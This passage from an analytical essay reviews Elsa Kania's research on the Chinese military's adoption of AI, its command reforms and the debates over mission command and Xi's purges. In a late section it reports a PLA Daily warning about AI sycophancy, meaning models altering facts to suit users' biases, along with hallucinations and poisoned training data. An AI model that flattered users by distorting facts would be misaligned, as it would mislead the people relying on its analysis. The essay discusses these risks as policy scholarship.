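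The nuclear precedent may be too encouraging. A country can explain how a lock works without revealing much about the weapon it secures. Serious discussion of how to test a military AI system could reveal what the system does and where it fails, and rivals have strong reasons to hide both. General advice on testing would be easier to share, though it would do less to prevent accidents.

### Whether such reports feed the race

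Some analysts think that talk of a race makes the danger worse. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's 2017 report, argues in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the "AI arms race" narrative mistakes where the danger lies and creates new risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) called the framing "both wrong and counterproductive" and favored a mix of competition and cooperation. New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* warns that treating AI as one technology, as the framing does, could lead American policymakers to mishandle its risks.

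These criticisms concern how people talk about AI, and by 2018 Kania shared most of them. But a version of the objection still applies to her work. Telling the Pentagon that China may overtake it gives it a reason to move faster, whatever she calls the competition. Her own evidence shows that the PLA studied the Third Offset, feared a "technological surprise attack" and looked for ways to respond. She then urged the Pentagon to take that response into account. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe, so both arm.

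Kania argues in her essays that the competition is real and that rivals can still cooperate to prevent accidents. That is a good reply to anyone who accuses her of inventing a race, since Chinese officers were writing about AI before she was. It is a weaker reply to the charge that she sped one up, because officials can take her advice on competing and ignore her advice on talks. Without work like hers, though, American officials would have to guess at the PLA's intentions, and uninformed guesses could easily be more alarming than her reports.

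### What procurement records add

Most of the 2017 report covered what the PLA said it wanted or was researching. Kania also looked for signs of spending and found, for example, that the PLA was funding work on AI to help fighter pilots make decisions. But one purchase she identified was a single deep-learning workstation, which a computing institute at the National University of Defense Technology bought in July 2017.

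In February 2026 CSET published a study based on thousands of procurement requests that the PLA had issued in 2023 and 2024. Such requests can show things that doctrinal writing cannot, because an office that invites bids has to define a need and expects to spend money on it, while an officer can predict a revolution in warfare without doing either. They can also show which part of the military wants a system, and when. The number of requests suggests that the PLA has moved beyond the "early stages of speculation and experimentation" that Kania described.

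But a request shows only that the PLA wants a system, and often that it lacks one. It does not show that a supplier delivered the system, that the system worked or that troops used it. Secret purchases may never become public. Doctrinal writing remains the better guide to why the PLA wants a system and how it imagines a war.

Later research supports Kania's emphasis on command. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) describes a move from AI in individual weapons towards a "battle brain", similar to the "command brain" in the writings Kania cited eight years earlier. Bresnick and McFaul's findings on civilian technology also appear to support her expectation that the PLA would draw on private companies.

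The PLA's actual progress is much harder to establish. Nouwens concludes that nobody can accurately measure how deeply it has integrated AI into its current forces. In 2017 Kania noticed "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" among PLA writers. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, later took up the question in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025). If the PLA does overestimate AI, large orders would reflect that mistake as much as military strength.

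Procurement records are also unlikely to show whether the PLA would take humans out of the loop. A specification might require a button for approving each strike, but the PLA's orders and training would determine whether operators had to use it.

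## The dissertation on Chinese military command and her recent work

By 2025 Kania had moved from studying the technology that the PLA wanted to studying how its officers would make decisions with it. Her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, is entirely about command, which was one of several topics in "Battlefield Singularity". A notice for a talk on 10 September 2025, JF Books' *Fellows of the Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2025), still lists her as a doctoral candidate, which fits the autumn date that CNAS gives for her degree. She has since discussed the dissertation on the maritime security podcast Sea Control, in *China's Command Revolution with Elsa Kania*.

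She uses "command" broadly to include giving orders, the theories that officers learn, the structure of headquarters, information systems and the training of commanders. She also includes political work, the Party's indoctrination and supervision of its troops.

### The expectation she disputes

Many scholars and American military observers expect an army under Party control to command badly in a modern war. In the PLA, the regular commander shares command with a political commissar, an officer responsible for loyalty to the Party. Military Times' *China’s military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) notes that this arrangement exists at every level, from army headquarters to submarines on patrol. The commander and commissar must agree before a unit acts, and officers whose careers depend on loyalty have good reason to wait for orders. Western armies try instead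 to use mission command, in which superiors set the goal and subordinates choose how to reach it, so a unit can carry on after losing contact with its headquarters.

In a paper for RAND, a US research institute, Timothy Heath (2025) argues that the PLA exists mainly to keep the Party in power and has put loyalty ahead of combat readiness throughout its history, especially since the Korean War. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, places views like Heath's at the dovish end of a wide range of specialist opinion.

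Kania argues that the PLA can combine central control with initiative and decentralised fighting "within certain limits", but she does not claim that it has adopted the Western model. In her account, Chinese leaders adjust the style of command to the kind of operation and the level of war, weighing the benefits of autonomy against the political risk. On this view, Beijing could keep missile launches under tight control and still let a battalion commander choose his own route. She considers the changes so far "tantamount to a revolution in command".

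### How ideas about technology change command

In Kania's theory, the leadership first announces a priority. Strategists, officers and scientists then work out what it means for future war. They study new technology and foreign militaries, and they treat war as something close to a science, with an academic discipline called "military command science". The concepts that gain acceptance then reshape how the PLA organises, equips and trains its commanders. Kania calls this process "ideation".

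An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, describes such a sequence. China's 2002 defence white paper stated that "the form of war is developing in the direction of informationization". Chinese military writers then argued vigorously about what that would involve. In 2019 the government made a very similar forecast about intelligentization. If Kania is right, the current debate about AI should also end in changes to command.

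The changes need explaining because armies tend to reform after a defeat or under an imminent threat, and their bureaucracies resist. The PLA changed a great deal without fighting a major war. Kania weighs her theory against four others:

- Strategic culture, meaning a country's lasting habits of thought about war, accounts more easily for what stays the same than for what changes.
- Theories of civil-military relations start from the Party's need to control the army. They explain the commissars well, but not why the Party would encourage initiative.
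- Organisational theories expect each service to protect its budget and routines, and so predict slow and partial reform.
- Emulation means copying successful foreign militaries, above all that of the United States.

She doesn't dismiss any of these explanations, but thinks ideas about technology better account for the full extent of the change. Emulation is the hardest to separate from her own theory, because the PLA's experts form their ideas partly by reading about American wars. To tell the two apart, she needs cases where the PLA studied a foreign model and then did something different.

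She uses process tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events in enough detail to check whether the supposed cause led to the result. She applies it in five chapters to concepts, structures, political work, information systems, and the training and education of commanders. A sixth chapter examines the current debate on AI. She draws on Chinese military textbooks, journals and media, and on episodes from the PLA's history and recent operations.

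This suits a question about how change happened, but relying on published sources somewhat biases the evidence toward her answer. Concepts are discussed at length in journals, while a quarrel between two generals over who controls a headquarters may never appear there. All five cases also come from one army under one ruling party, so they can't show that the same ideas would have had the same effect elsewhere.

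### From the 1973 pilot to the joint command centres

Her 2025 paper *Command Confrontation* traces the PLA's command systems to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in "command automation" in the Second Artillery Force, as the PLA's missile force was then called. The project aimed to use computers and communications links to pass information and orders. After a successful demonstration, the Central Military Commission extended the effort to the rest of the armed forces in 1978, with Deng Xiaoping's personal support.

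The PLA introduced the first systems during the 1980s, but Chinese computers and communications were too backward for them to work well. Underground fibre-optic cables and communications satellites gradually provided better links. The 1991 Gulf War and NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo then showed Chinese officers what a networked force could do. NATO also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo campaign. Beijing at first believed the bombing was deliberate, and Chinese leaders sped up work on weapons to counter a stronger opponent.

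By then the PLA had many command systems that could not share information with one another. In the early 2000s it pushed for common standards, and its General Staff brought in an "integrated command platform" that all the services could use. The PLA also developed data links that Kania thinks were probably modelled on American and NATO ones.

The PLA changed its headquarters last. In January 2016 it set up a joint operations command centre under the Central Military Commission, along with new theatre commands. Each theatre command has its own command centre and directs the forces of several services in one region. Such commands had previously existed only in wartime. Kania told Minnich that they were now "fully standing" and "quite functional" in peacetime, so the PLA would not have to set up its wartime headquarters as a war began.

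This history supports her theory only in part. Leaders set the direction and experts spent decades on the concepts, as she would expect. But the largest shifts followed foreign wars, and the data links look like plain emulation. She replies that the PLA built in more resilience and redundancy than the systems it emulated had, and the buried cables are one example. The history also gives some support to organisational theory, since the services took almost thirty years to get a common platform, and standing joint commands took more than a decade longer.

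The PLA's new headquarters did not produce better commanders. From 2015, Xi and other leaders complained of "five incapables": some officers could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The PLA responded with more realistic exercises against specialised opposing units, which is what "command confrontation" refers to in Kania's title. Its newspaper urges frontline commanders to use their own judgement, which it calls "subjective initiative".

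Kania thinks the progress is real, though PLA commentaries still admit that the five problems are not "fully resolved". Articles urging officers to take initiative show that the leadership wants it, but they are poor evidence that a battalion commander feels safe taking it. A newspaper might repeat the appeal because few officers respond.

### What she now says about AI in command

In her recent work, Kania treats AI mainly as a way to handle information faster. Satellites can analyse images on board and send down only what matters, and software can match weapons to targets or suggest courses of action. The National University of Defense Technology developed a system called War Skull for war games, and the PLA has reportedly begun to put such systems into operational use.

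Large language models have widened this interest. PLA researchers saw from ChatGPT that China was behind, but the later success of the Chinese company DeepSeek encouraged them. Hu Xiaofeng, a war-gaming expert at the PLA's National Defense University, expected ChatGPT to be useful for analysing data and supporting decisions. Other PLA researchers have proposed command systems made up of several AI agents. Some of Kania's other examples come from air shows and company advertising, which are weaker evidence. She says public information does not reveal how much progress the PLA has made.

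Her emphasis has changed most on the role of people. In 2017 she wrote of a battlefield singularity and suspected that the PLA might take humans out of the loop. *Command Confrontation* stresses the PLA's interest in combining human and machine intelligence, which PLA experts think faster and more complex wars will require, and does not mention a singularity. Kania still finds the PLA "relatively pragmatic", in that it seeks the most effective arrangement and does not treat human control as an absolute requirement.

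She has also changed her emphasis on trust. In 2017 she suggested that PLA commanders might prefer machines because they distrusted their subordinates. In her dissertation she credits the PLA with a growing capacity for initiative at lower levels. Both could be true of different officers, but distrust would favour using AI to replace junior commanders' judgement, while growing initiative would favour using it to support that judgement.

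PLA writers have not settled how far AI should automate command decisions. According to InternetUA's summary of an August 2026 Bloomberg report, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, wanted AI to automate decision-making in real time. In another article in *China Military Science*, scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint human-machine decision-making, with algorithms helping commanders process information and plan.

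Kania writes more than before about what could go wrong inside a headquarters. She cites a 2022 *PLA Daily* article on the "cocoon room effect", in which an algorithm keeps showing a commander information similar to what he has already seen, which narrows his view of the battle. Language models also produce false information, which a busy staff may not catch. An enemy could make this worse by corrupting a system's training data.

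The PLA is still worried about this. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that *PLA Daily* called AI models' altering of facts to suit their users' biases a "severe threat". An army that rewards political conformity seems especially vulnerable, since its human staff may also alter facts to suit their superiors.

In the dissertation, Kania also warns that complex new systems could add friction and slow down the decisions they are meant to speed up. If neither Beijing nor Washington knows what the other's AI can do, each may misread the other in a crisis, and accidents become more likely. Nouwens expects AI-enabled command to raise the risk of escalation because it would be hard to understand how the PLA had reached a decision or what data it had used.

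Faster software would not remove the delay at the top, either. Kania told Minnich that on strategic decisions "the buck stops with Xi Jinping", and warned that he could become a bottleneck if a crisis spread across several theatres. This concedes a good deal to the people she disagrees with, though she had never claimed that the PLA was decentralising strategic decisions.

### Whether the PLA can decentralise

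In January 2026, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues at RAND summarised their study of Chinese military writings, which overlaps a good deal with Kania's, in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*. They find that some PLA researchers favour mission command because new technology and large volumes of data will put growing demands on human decision-makers. Mission command conflicts with Beijing's preference for political control, so the RAND researchers expect the PLA to adopt it unevenly and incompletely.

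They describe three possible futures. The PLA might fully adopt mission command, which would make it faster and more resilient and could embolden China's leaders to use force. It might keep its centralised system. Or senior leaders might support delegation while mid-level commanders distrust their subordinates. In that case, some units would perform well and others would exceed their authority, and senior commanders would often bypass the levels of command in between.

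Kania also expects a mixture of control and autonomy, so uneven autonomy within the PLA would not by itself prove her wrong. She thinks leaders choose the mixture, giving more freedom where the benefits outweigh the risks, whereas in RAND's third future it comes from mistrust. Exercises might help to distinguish the two explanations. If freedom varies with the mission, that favours Kania's, but if similar units with similar missions have very different amounts of it, RAND's is better.

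Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues directly disagree with Kania on another point. They argue that even if the PLA fully adopted mission command, commanders would still share power with commissars, which slows decisions, and micromanagement could leave frontline units with autonomy "in name only". Wirth similarly finds that Xi's centralisation of power works against the mission command that PLA doctrine prescribes. If these researchers are right, Kania's evidence from textbooks and reforms overstates how much freedom commanders would have in a war.

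Jaehwan Lim (2026) objects in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the military purges and the PLA's embrace of AI have a common cause: Xi does not fully trust his commanders' competence and hopes machines can compensate. On 24 January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. The investigations left only Xi and a career discipline inspector on the commission.

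Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for phrases about AI and command. Articles asserting that a human commander has the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold over the same period, and articles linking it to command roughly tripled. Much of the rise therefore reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of the subject. But the newspaper kept repeating the official line as enthusiasm for AI grew, and that line agrees with Kania's account of a PLA that wants to keep people in command.

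They differ over motive. Lim's explanation is one of the civil-military theories that Kania finds less compelling. It fits the events of 2026 better than hers does, but it explains the origins of the policy less well. The PLA's Joint Staff Department was already calling for AI in command in 2016, years before the current purges, and the automation programme began under Zhou. Xi's distrust may explain why AI appeals to him now, but not why the PLA took it up.

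The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) partly supports her mechanism. It finds that the PLA's earlier faith in AI and drone swarms is probably skewing what it learns from Ukraine, where cheap, simple drones dominate. Ideas about technology do seem to steer the PLA, but they can also slow its adaptation. Xi's purges add to the problem, because an officer who questions an approved idea risks prosecution.

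The most recent assessment, *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), published by CSIS in November, is also among the less favourable to Kania. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman argue that dual command could limit initiative in wartime and that the PLA will probably struggle with joint operations. They interviewed military operators from the United States and five Asia-Pacific countries or territories who had dealt with the PLA directly, which gave them evidence that Chinese textbooks cannot provide. They also deliberately looked for weaknesses, to correct for reports that dwell on strengths. In CSIS's *Inside the PLA’s Accelerating Modernization*, the analyst John Culver argues that the PLA is becoming a much more capable joint force even as Xi purges its leaders.

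Culver's two trends can coexist for a while, because arresting a command centre's chief leaves its data links in place. Losing experienced commanders does more damage to the human side of command, where the PLA had already admitted to problems. Kania finished her dissertation before Zhang and Liu fell from power, and Jones and colleagues say it is unclear whether the PLA is replacing its purged officers with people who can fight.
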